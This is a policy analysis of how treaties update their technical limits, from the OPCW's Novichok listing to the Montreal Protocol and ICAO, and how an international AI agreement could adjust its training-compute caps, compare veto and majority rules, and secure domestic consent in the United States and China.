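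From 7 June 2020, states had to tell the OPCW about transfers of the new chemicals to other parties. They also had to declare facilities that worked with the chemicals, report planned and past activities every year, and accept inspections. The first declarations, covering plans for 2021, were due on 2 October 2020, so some facilities could remain undeclared for almost four months after the listing took effect. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt.

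A slow listing also gives a state time to remove what it would otherwise have to declare. According to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began at a research centre in Shikhany, in southern Russia. Costanzi and Koblentz report that in April 2018 Russia announced plans to demolish the site. If it finished before June 2020, it did not have to declare the site under the new listing. More than two years passed between the announcement and the listing, and eight months of that were due to Russia's own objection.

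### How far a general ban makes up for a slow list

The general ban let governments respond to the Salisbury attack without waiting for the schedules to change. The United Kingdom and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats in 2018. In January 2019, while the joint proposal was still in its objection period, the European Union imposed sanctions on two suspects and on the head and deputy head of Russian military intelligence.

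Within months, a poisoning showed that the new list was incomplete. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia on 20 August 2020, 74 days after the list took effect. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) reports that his samples contained a nerve agent that resembled two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. The general ban still covered it, and in October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other parties used the Convention to demand an explanation from Russia. According to Kelle, Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions. Kelle concludes that no list can ever be complete.

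Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) concludes that poisoning was the likely cause of death, while Russia maintains that he died naturally. Epibatidine is not listed in the version of Schedule 1 that took effect in 2020, but the five governments still reported a breach of the Convention to the OPCW (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026).

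FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tougher policy towards Russia, argues that the OPCW has imposed no meaningful penalties on the country for any of this. If so, the problem is enforcement, and adding chemicals to the schedules more quickly would not solve it.

A general ban is also a poor guide for inspectors. If they find a large undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical, the state has broken its duty to declare it, whatever the stock was for. If the chemical is not listed, inspectors have to show that the stock was not meant for a peaceful purpose or was too large for one. Kelle adds that many of the officials who apply the Convention are not chemists and need a list to work from. The slow update therefore left the ban on Novichoks intact, but reduced the chance of discovering a stock before someone used it.

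An AI agreement could similarly combine an updatable limit on training compute with a general ban on training any model for a purpose such as designing biological weapons. Even if the limit became too high, a developer who trained a model for a forbidden purpose would still be breaking the agreement.

Banning purposes would help less with AI than it does with chemical weapons, because a developer with peaceful intentions could still train a dangerous model by accident. An AI agreement could ban dangerous capabilities instead, but developers and inspectors may not know what a model can do until someone has trained it. An outdated compute limit would therefore leave a larger gap than an outdated schedule of chemicals.

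States would also find it harder to agree on a lower compute limit than on the Novichok listings. The Dutch ambassador told the Council that the Novichok families had no known permitted use, so listing them cost legitimate companies almost nothing. A lower compute limit could stop companies from training profitable models, so their governments would have a reason to object to each reduction.

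## How AI agreements and draft treaties would change their own limits

No treaty in force limits the computing power a developer may use to train an AI model. Governments have adopted one binding treaty on AI, but it contains no such limit and its amendment procedure is slow. Faster procedures exist only in researchers' drafts, which differ on whether the United States and China could each veto a change.

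### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with the three principles in its title. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories by late October 2026, but only the European Union had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU did so on 15 May 2026.

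The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member of the Council. None of the EU's member states has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from other European signatories, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

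Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024), any party can propose an amendment. The conference of the parties gives an opinion, and the Committee of Ministers, on which only Council of Europe members sit, decides whether to approve it. Every party must then accept the amendment, which enters into force 30 days after the last acceptance. Because there is no deadline for acceptance, one government can block a change for all the others by doing nothing. Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which also needed every party's acceptance, took six years to enter into force.

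This matters less because the convention has no numerical limits that could go out of date. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traces its general wording to the negotiations. The United States had no comprehensive AI law and pushed for high-level principles. The European Commission and many EU governments preferred a less demanding text that many countries would join. Hoxtell concludes that the convention adapts well to new technology but will probably have limited effect, because it exempts most private-sector activity and national security uses of AI.

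Each party can decide how to deal with the risks from private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to these companies, while the EU declared that it would use its AI Act. The EU can therefore change what companies must do by amending its own law, without asking the other parties. This is quick, but it would not help states that wanted to change a shared limit together.

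The United States and China have announced no binding limits on AI, so an update procedure would have nothing to change yet. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

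### What a training limit counts

A limit can cap the total number of operations in a training run, measured in FLOP, or the speed of the hardware, measured in FLOP per second, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. The most detailed draft treaty uses both. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

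| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

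The definitions close some loopholes. A training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first, largest stage. Developers must count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they cannot stay under the limit by switching to less precise arithmetic. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as further training and falls under the lower limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

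Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft limits the number of training operations instead. This substitute gets worse over time as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would in two years produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft also restricts AI research to slow this trend, but they expect some progress to continue.

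A lower limit is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 1,600 could do it in about a week. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 such chips but might miss smaller ones. They conclude that as a limit falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. States could therefore agree on a lower number within days and still be unable to check compliance, unless informants and chip sales records provided the missing evidence.

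### Who can change the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft

The agreement's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. The training limits are in the agreement's articles, so changing them would normally require an amendment, but the draft lets the technical body change them unless either Council member vetoes the change.

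If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone and immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that must be monitored, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires both governments to agree.

Fundamental changes to the purposes of the articles or to how the agreement is governed require an amendment. The Council sends the proposal to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Other parties can suggest amendments but can't vote on them or object to them.

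The draft leaves unclear whether the United States or China could veto an emergency change during its thirty days. The emergency clause keeps the change in effect for that period, but another clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues comment that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". If the general veto applies at once, either government could cancel a new limit on the day the Director-General announced it. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General could reimpose the same change for another thirty days after it lapsed.

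The procedure for routine changes has a different gap. The technical body can make these changes, subject to a veto, but the veto has no deadline. This wording suggests that a routine change stands if neither government reacts, whereas an emergency change ends. A minor correction to a definition might therefore stay in force while an urgent cut in the training limit lapses. The list of articles open to routine change also omits the one on banned research, perhaps by oversight, even though the emergency power covers it.

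The technical body can also tighten control without changing any limit. It can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities. Inspectors from either the United States or China can also refuse to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. If the Council could not agree on a lower cap, either government could hold everyone to 10^22 FLOP by refusing every application. The other would probably respond by refusing approvals too, but neither could lower the 10^22 threshold itself by refusing applications. The technical body can also loosen control by exempting activities it considers safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above the main limit, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption.

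### The price of two vetoes

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most responsive when few parties must approve changes. Two governments can settle a question quickly if they want the same thing, and each would keep the veto it has generally wanted in other treaties.

The consensus rule is also meant to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it makes tightening them just as hard. Better algorithms make an unchanged cap more permissive every year, so a deadlock favours whichever government wants the looser limit. Without arguing for any relaxation, that government could get the same result by withholding its consent to a tighter cap while the technology improved.

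All the other parties would have to accept what the United States and China decided. Current procedures usually give states outside the deciding body some protection, such as the right of ICAO members to disapprove a standard or notify a difference. Under this agreement, a government that objected could only withdraw on twelve months' notice, and during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their interests, and they allow the Council to grow, though each new member would add another veto.

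The procedure could also create a constitutional problem in the United States, because an amendment would take effect once the American and Chinese representatives agreed, without a Senate vote. The D.C. Circuit raised a similar concern in *NRDC v. EPA*, even though that case involved only exemptions for a pesticide.

### Majority voting in the book's draft

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website has its own draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. This draft has much the same limits and the same thirty-day emergency power as Scher and colleagues' draft, but different voting rules.

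Its Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the other ten members are elected for two-year terms. When the Director-General changes a limit in an emergency, the Council first seeks consensus on whether to keep the change. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to make a new limit permanent for every party, even if the United States and China both oppose it.

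*Article XIV* of the draft uses the same majority rule for routine technical changes. Amendments are much harder to pass. A third of the parties must support considering one, and it then fails if any party votes against it. A shortcut applies if the Council recommends the amendment, which then counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This resembles the objection period in Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but without the conference vote that can overrule an objector, so a single small state could block an amendment that every other government wanted.

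| | Scher and colleagues | The book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China, with room for more | 15 members |
| Emergency change by the Director-General | Thirty days | Thirty days |
| Keeping the change after that | Both governments must agree | Majority vote if there is no consensus after 24 hours |
| Exempting an activity from the limits | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes it | Two thirds of the Council |
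| Amending the treaty | Council members only, by consensus | No party may vote against it, or none may reject it within 90 days |

If all 15 members vote, eight can raise the training limit for everyone, but it takes ten to grant an exemption that lets a hospital group train one large medical model. A government that wanted an exemption might find it easier to campaign for a higher limit.

The large difference between a majority and near-unanimity also gives states a reason to fight over what counts as technical. A government that opposed a lower limit could call it a fundamental revision, which any party can block. Opponents of the shipping emissions charge similarly argued that compulsory payments did not belong in MARPOL's Annex VI. The article on amendments does not name anyone to settle such a dispute.

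Majority voting would prevent deadlock, but the United States and China would have to agree to it first. A vote also cannot compel a country that is able to avoid the limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses this for a proposal to build tamper-resistant controls into AI chips and limit the size of clusters of chips that lack them. It recommends that states continuously renegotiate such limits by consensus, because nothing could stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving out the controls. It leaves open how formal the institution for these negotiations should be. On that view, the vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft mostly give the two countries a power they would have anyway. China would be less able to avoid the limits if it still depended on imported chips or chipmaking equipment.

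### When to relax a limit

Scher and colleagues want restrictions to stay until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but they do not specify the exact conditions. Finke (2026) considers possible conditions in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed on a training-compute limit and would raise it in steps as conditions were met. None of the eight arms control and environmental regimes he surveyed has conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its aim. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early.

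Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the risk, how much sovereignty they leave to governments, how easily others can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them, in that order of importance.

| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute that it has arrived | It has no connection to the risk, and developers can prepare to scale up as soon as it passes |
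| Progress in safety research and preparedness, judged by experts | Tracks the risk most closely | Governments may not accept the experts' judgement |
| No serious AI incidents | Courts and insurers already assess damage | Somebody who wants to keep the limit could cause an incident, and safe small models prove little about larger ones |
| A joint international AI project | Removes the race between companies | It needs cooperation on an unusual scale, and a state whose membership is required could keep the limit in force by staying out |

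More specific safety tests have problems too. Finke cites an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. They got harmful answers in many cases, but no tester succeeded on all ten test tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the treaty had allowed a higher limit once a system passed the first test, states would have raised the limit too early.

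Because nobody yet knows the right conditions, Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years and set up an organisation to propose them. If the parties cannot agree on its proposals by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. In a deadlock, Scher and colleagues' draft keeps a limit in force until both Council members agree to relax it, whereas Finke's whole agreement expires unless the parties agree to continue. A government that wants to be free of the limit can therefore wait for Finke's agreement to expire. As a partial remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the move to the next phase.

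### Why Finke proposes four months' notice

Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. His example is a country outside the agreement that has enough chips to train a model at the limit and has begun building a data centre for them. The signatories would need to be free of their obligations before it caught up. He chose four months because one company finished a frontier facility in about that time, although the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months. He cites a study of 86 international agreements in which about 28% had a shorter notice period.

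Finke's argument depends on the size of the limit. He assumes a limit so high that a single training run would need a large American data centre. A run at Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 1,600 H100 chips for a week, which a country could install in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that smaller facilities might take less time to build. At that scale, his reasoning would lead to a notice period of weeks, and other parties would have little reason to trust a promise that a rival could drop so quickly.

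Scher and colleagues chose twelve months to give the departing state time to disarm. It would have to cooperate with inspectors and give up or disable its large clusters during the notice period, so that it could not start a race on the day it left. Finke treats withdrawal mainly as a protection for the state that leaves, while Scher and colleagues treat it mainly as a danger to the states that stay. They disagree less than their notice periods suggest, because Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

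A government that loses a vote on a new limit can still withdraw from the treaty as a last resort, so the notice period for withdrawal affects how well updates work. If the period is short, the country the majority most wanted to bind might soon leave after a vote for a much lower limit. But governments would be more reluctant to join a treaty that let others outvote them if the notice period were long.

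### A framework convention with later protocols

States could also adopt a framework convention before they agree on specific limits. The convention would set general duties and create institutions, and governments would fill in the details later through protocols. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that this may be the most workable model for AI. The usual alternative is a series of separate single-issue treaties with no common institutions to develop them.

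Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have achieved little. They therefore favour a hybrid that has a wide scope but also sets specific obligations, and ways to carry them out, where states already agree. The Council of Europe's convention has the wide scope, but Hoxtell's account suggests that its negotiators left out much of the rest to attract more signatories.

A protocol is normally a treaty in its own right, so each one may need its own ratification, and a state that has joined the convention can stay out of the protocol. The United States, for example, ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol. If states used a new protocol each time they wanted to lower a training limit, they would face the same delay as with ordinary amendments.

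The Montreal Protocol, a protocol to the 1985 ozone convention, shows how to reduce this problem. States had to ratify it separately, but its adjustment procedure then let them tighten its limits without ratifying again. The Kyoto Protocol had no such procedure for its emission limits, so the Doha Amendment took a long time to enter into force.

A protocol on AI training would therefore need both a first limit and a fast way to change it. The fast procedure would cover only what the protocol already regulated. If states later wanted to restrict how developers run models after training, they would probably have to ratify another protocol, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol needed the Kigali Amendment before they could limit HFCs.

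## How long each procedure would take to change an AI limit

States that wanted a protocol with an adjustable training limit could copy an existing treaty's procedure for changing obligations. Under the treaties' rules, the faster procedures take between three months and two years, but most changes have taken longer.

| Procedure | Legal minimum | In practice | Who decides | Who can block | Who can escape | What it can change |
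|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance | About 9 months (ozone convention) | 33 months (Kigali) to over 8 years (Doha) | The parties, then each government | Governments that do nothing, if there are enough of them | Any party that does not accept | Anything |
| Provisional application | No wait after adoption | Up to 4 months after adoption, if agreed at the start | Each state for itself | Nobody, once the text is agreed | Any state | Anything in the agreed text |
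| Tacit acceptance at IMO | 22 months (MARPOL), 24 months (SOLAS) | Usually 2 to 4 years | Two thirds of parties voting | About a third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | Any party that objects in time | Technical rules in annexes |
| ICAO annex | Just over 3 months | About 32 months, including drafting | 24 of 36 Council members | 13 Council members, or a majority of all states | Any state, by notice, except over the high seas | Rules on air navigation |
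| ICAO manual | No fixed period | 39 days after approval (battery ban) | The Council | Council members | A state that reports different rules | Details that an annex leaves to the manual |
| Montreal adjustment | 6 months | 14 months (1995) | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority in each group of countries | Over a third of votes, or half of either group | Nobody, except by leaving | Limits on listed chemicals |
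| WHO regulations | 16 months | 28 and 44 months | The Health Assembly | Nobody after adoption | Any state that rejects in time | Five health subjects |
| Chemical weapons lists | Just over 3 months | 20 months, with an objection | The Executive Council, or the Conference if a party objects | Over a third of votes at the Conference | Nobody, except by leaving | Lists of chemicals and some technical rules |
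| Emergency change in Scher and colleagues' draft | None | Never used | The Director-General, then the United States and China | Either of the two | Nobody, except by leaving | Training limits, cluster size, banned research |

### A cut from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP

Suppose an AI agreement with a training limit of 10^24 FLOP is already in force. On 1 January 2027, one party formally proposes a tenfold cut, to 10^23 FLOP. The procedure determines when the new limit becomes binding.

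| New limit binds in | Procedure and assumptions |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | A council changes the number in a manual as quickly as ICAO banned the batteries, with the text ready |
| April 2027 | A council changes an annex at ICAO's legal minimum |
| July 2027 | The parties adopt a Montreal-style adjustment after six months' notice and apply it at once, or apply an amendment provisionally |
| December 2027 | The Chemical Weapons Convention's normal timetable, with no objection |
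| March 2028 | An adjustment at the pace of 1995 |
| May 2028 | The health regulations' minimum |
| August 2028 | The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure, with an objection like Russia's |
| January 2029 | The SOLAS minimum |
| October 2029 | Explicit acceptance at the pace of the Kigali Amendment |

Changing a training limit should take closer to the legal minimum time than changing a rule for ships or aircraft, because the new text is one number and developers need no new equipment to comply. Governments might still take years to agree on the number, as they did with HCFCs.

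### What the old limit allows in the meantime

While a change is waiting to take effect, the old limit becomes looser, because better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen starting date. If efficiency improves k-fold a year, a fixed limit permits k^(t/12) times as much effective compute after t months.

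| Delay | Procedure that takes about this long | Growth in effective compute if k = 3 | If k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A change to an ICAO manual | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | A Montreal adjustment at the legal minimum | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 14 months | The 1995 Montreal adjustment | 3.6 | 14.7 |
| 18 months | The SOLAS minimum, counted from adoption instead of proposal | 5.2 | 31.6 |

k = 3 is an illustrative value based on the estimate in Scher and colleagues' draft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same figure and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Together, these trends would divide the cost of reaching a given capability by almost four each year. A delay therefore also lets more organisations afford to train a dangerous model.

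The value k = 10 is a more recent estimate, which Anson Ho gave as a best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). It measures how fast the total training compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. The estimate covers the later stages of training and counts better data as well as better algorithms. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, which would mean growth of between 2.2-fold and 96-fold after 14 months.

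Efficiency gains cancel out a tenfold cut in the limit if it is delayed by 12/log10(k) months, which is 25 months for k = 3 and 12 months for k = 10. If the cut took the 24 months that SOLAS requires and k was 3, the new limit would allow nearly as much effective compute when it took effect as the old limit did when the cut was proposed. If k was 10, it would allow ten times as much.

Other estimates differ widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models' estimated capabilities with their training compute, gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with results ranging from 1 to 50.

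All these figures come from a period when developers kept making their training runs larger, and a cap would change that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from scaling up, which the agreement would forbid. Ho's article estimates from those experiments a rate of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, though the experiments were five orders of magnitude smaller. A cap could also slow research if it left researchers with less computing power for experiments.

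But a low limit could also raise k. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in this example. Developers under the limit would mostly be catching up with larger models, and they could train on those models' outputs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and one way of averaging the results gives the 60-fold rate in the title. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the limit would lose its effect in under seven months.

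Tenfold a year seems a reasonable planning figure, provided drafters expect it to be badly wrong in one direction or the other. An agreement could also try to lower k directly. In Scher and colleagues' draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could therefore ban a technique, such as training on a stronger model's outputs, without changing the limit.

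A long wait also gives developers time to train models under the old limit. A cluster of 1,600 H100 chips could complete about 60 training runs of 10^24 FLOP during a 14-month update, and the new limit would not undo them.

### New activities and opposition from a major power

The example so far assumes that the agreement already covers training and that both major powers want the cut. The next table changes each assumption in turn. In the first case, the agreement covers only training, but developers get dangerous results by running existing models with far more computing power. In the second, the United States or China opposes the cut to 10^23.

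| Procedure | Limit on running models | Training cut that one major power opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance | Works slowly | Does not bind the opponent |
| Provisional application | Works for willing states | Does not bind the opponent |
| Tacit acceptance | Works if the activity fits an existing annex | The opponent opts out, or finds enough allies to block the cut |
| ICAO annex | Works if the treaty's purpose is broad enough | The opponent notifies a difference |
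| WHO regulations | Works only within the listed subjects | The opponent rejects the cut |
| Montreal adjustment | Fails, because the activity needs an amendment | Binds the opponent if it is outvoted and stays in the treaty |
| Chemical weapons lists | Fails, because the procedure adds chemicals, not new kinds of duty | Binds the opponent after a delay, if it is outvoted |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Works at once if both powers agree to an amendment | Lapses after thirty days at most |

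In the first case, the breadth of the original treaty matters more than the speed of the procedure. The SOLAS annex covers ship safety in general, so governments could add two new chapters to it in May 1994. The chapters took effect on 1 January 1996, according to i-law, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol needed 33 months to bring HFCs under that treaty by amendment.

An AI agreement could avoid most of this problem by listing more activities than it restricts at first. For instance, it could set a limit on running models too high to affect anyone, which the parties could later lower by adjustment. Governments would rightly see this as a large grant of power. The treaty could reassure them by setting a floor below which the limit could fall only by amendment.

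Opposition from a major power is harder to overcome through treaty design. Only the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention have procedures that could legally bind the United States or China against its will, and neither country is known to have been outvoted under them. A powerful government also has ways to stop a change before the vote, as the dispute over the Net-Zero Framework showed.

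If a cut did not bind one major power, the other would probably refuse it too. Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the limit were near the frontier, a country bound 14 months before its rival could lose a seven-month lead. An agreement could therefore provide that a new limit binds both countries on the same day or binds neither. Each would keep a veto in practice, but neither would have to reject a change in advance for fear of being bound alone.

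A fast procedure still helps here, because a change that took three months would often be in force before an election could turn a supporting country into an opponent.

### Inspectors and regulators

A new limit has little effect until inspectors can check it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, much of the preparation would already be done for declared data centres, because inspectors there must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. On the day the limit fell to 10^23 FLOP, they would refuse any larger runs.

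Undeclared chips are the weak point, because the draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Those chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach 10^23. To keep the time at two years after a tenfold cut in the limit, the parties would have to lower the allowance to one or two chips, and Scher and colleagues expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may already be quite difficult. The draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models would then be no stricter than the main limit.

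Controls built into the chips could eventually make small clusters easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that robust versions need two to five more years of development, and that fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two. States could change the limit in a month but then wait years for a way to check it outside declared facilities. It would be safer to build monitoring for a limit ten times lower than the current one before anyone proposes lowering it that far.

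Governments also need legal power over the companies that train models, and the time needed to get it can differ between countries. The OPCW decision to list Novichok agents bound all parties from 7 June 2020, but Canada's official publication of the text gives 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada. The eight-month difference may reflect Canadian procedures.

China's industry ministry moved faster, publishing a matching revision of the country's list of controlled chemicals for public comment on 9 January 2020, a month after the OPCW notified governments of the change (ChemLinked, 2020). The ministry already had a list to revise. Each country would similarly need a regulator with the power to enforce whatever AI limit was current, and penalties for companies that ignored it, before the limit first changed.

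### Advance consent in the United States

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can defeat it if all 100 vote (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, 2026). When the Senate approves a treaty that contains an update procedure, it also accepts that later changes can bind the country without another Senate vote. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention on this basis.

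The Senate can limit this consent by attaching conditions when it approves a treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* describes. A condition requiring the president to object to every new limit until Congress had approved it could undo a fast procedure. Tacit acceptance would become explicit acceptance for the United States, and China would probably demand the same right.

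Negotiators would do better to discuss the procedure with senators before signing, because renegotiating a signed treaty is slow. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 had one main number, a cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. Renegotiating the treaty to meet the Senate's concerns delayed its entry into force by nearly 15 years, according to FAS's *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS*.

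Consent to the treaty would still not give an agency power over American developers. Congress would have to pass a statute that ties the domestic limit to the treaty's limit, including later changes. Congress did something similar for the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, though *NRDC v. EPA* left their automatic effect in American law uncertain. A safer statute would require the agency to issue its own rule within, say, 30 days of each change. That would add up to a month, but American courts would then be enforcing an American regulation.

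### Advance consent in China

In China, the State Council concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the legislature, the National People's Congress, ratifies certain treaties and important agreements (China Justice Observer, *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties*, 2022). Since 2023, officials have also had to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them (State Council, 2022). A limit on AI training would almost certainly go to both committees.

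Article 19 of the *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, requires China to change a treaty by the same procedure it used to conclude it. The article does not distinguish between an ordinary amendment and a new limit set under a procedure already in the treaty. On a strict reading, a cut to 10^23 would have to go back to the Standing Committee.

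China's experience with the chemical weapons lists suggests that it can accept changes that bind automatically. But Novichoks were of little use to Chinese companies, and an AI limit would matter far more to the leadership. When the Standing Committee ratified the agreement, it could settle whether later changes would bind China by expressly approving the update procedure and naming the body that may accept or reject a new number. Other parties should ask for this in writing, since a vague approval would leave China free to argue later that a cut it disliked had never bound it.

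The Party leadership would probably consider any large change, even if the law didn't require it to. If it had only a few days to decide, rejecting the change would be its safest response. A month or two would give both governments time to consult before the limit lost much of its value.

### Combining the procedures

No existing procedure meets every need, but several of them fill each other's gaps.

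**Provisional application at the start.** Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days after entry into force to find their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. If governments applied the treaty provisionally from signature, they could finish this work while their legislatures were still debating ratification. Most governments would need a new law to stop private training runs, so starting early would help more with inspections than with the limit. Setting an end date for provisional application would keep pressure on governments to ratify.

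An AI agreement could include **a schedule of automatic cuts**, like the Montreal Protocol, which sets dates on which its limits fall. A limit of 10^24 FLOP that fell threefold every year would be 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Governments would accept the whole schedule when they ratified, so each cut would have an update time of zero. If k were actually 10, the effective compute allowed would still grow about 3.3-fold a year, compared with tenfold under a fixed limit.

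Tying the schedule to measured progress would be more accurate in principle, but the estimates are too uncertain, and governments would argue about the statistics every year. Ho cites a criticism that one published method may overstate the growth rate as much as ninefold.

The parties would need a way to correct the numbers in the schedule when it proved too slow or too strict. An adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would suit this, but with a council that can meet at any time instead of an annual conference.

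**Temporary emergency changes.** An emergency cut in Scher and colleagues' draft lasts only 30 days. Every existing procedure with a fixed objection period takes longer, so a procedure modeled on one of them could not confirm the cut before it lapsed. If the cut lasted four months, a council would have time to vote within 30 days and governments could then have a 90-day objection period like the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Developers would stay under the lower limit throughout, which would also prevent a rush to train before the permanent change.

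### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A rule that makes tightening and loosening an AI limit equally hard favours loosening, because technical progress loosens a fixed limit in effect without any decision. Requiring fewer votes to tighten the limit than to loosen it can correct for this.

| Change | Who must agree | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cut | Nobody; the United States and China can stop it only together | The cut takes effect |
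| Emergency cut | The Director-General | The cut lapses after four months |
| Further permanent cut | The United States, China and a majority of the council | The schedule continues |
| Any increase | The same, after a favourable report from independent experts | The limit stays where it is |

Under these rules, either major power could refuse an unexpected permanent cut, which is probably necessary to get both to join. Neither could stop the scheduled cuts alone, so the limit would keep falling during a deadlock, whereas under Scher and colleagues' consensus rule it would stay fixed.

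The expert report should slow increases in the limit without making them impossible. Finke points out that somebody might spend money to keep an agreement in place after AI development had become safe. The experts could face pressure from the same people, and a government that thought the limit was no longer needed would eventually leave the agreement. A deadline for the report, perhaps six months after either government requested it, would at least force the experts to give an answer.

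### Error, abuse and refusal to join

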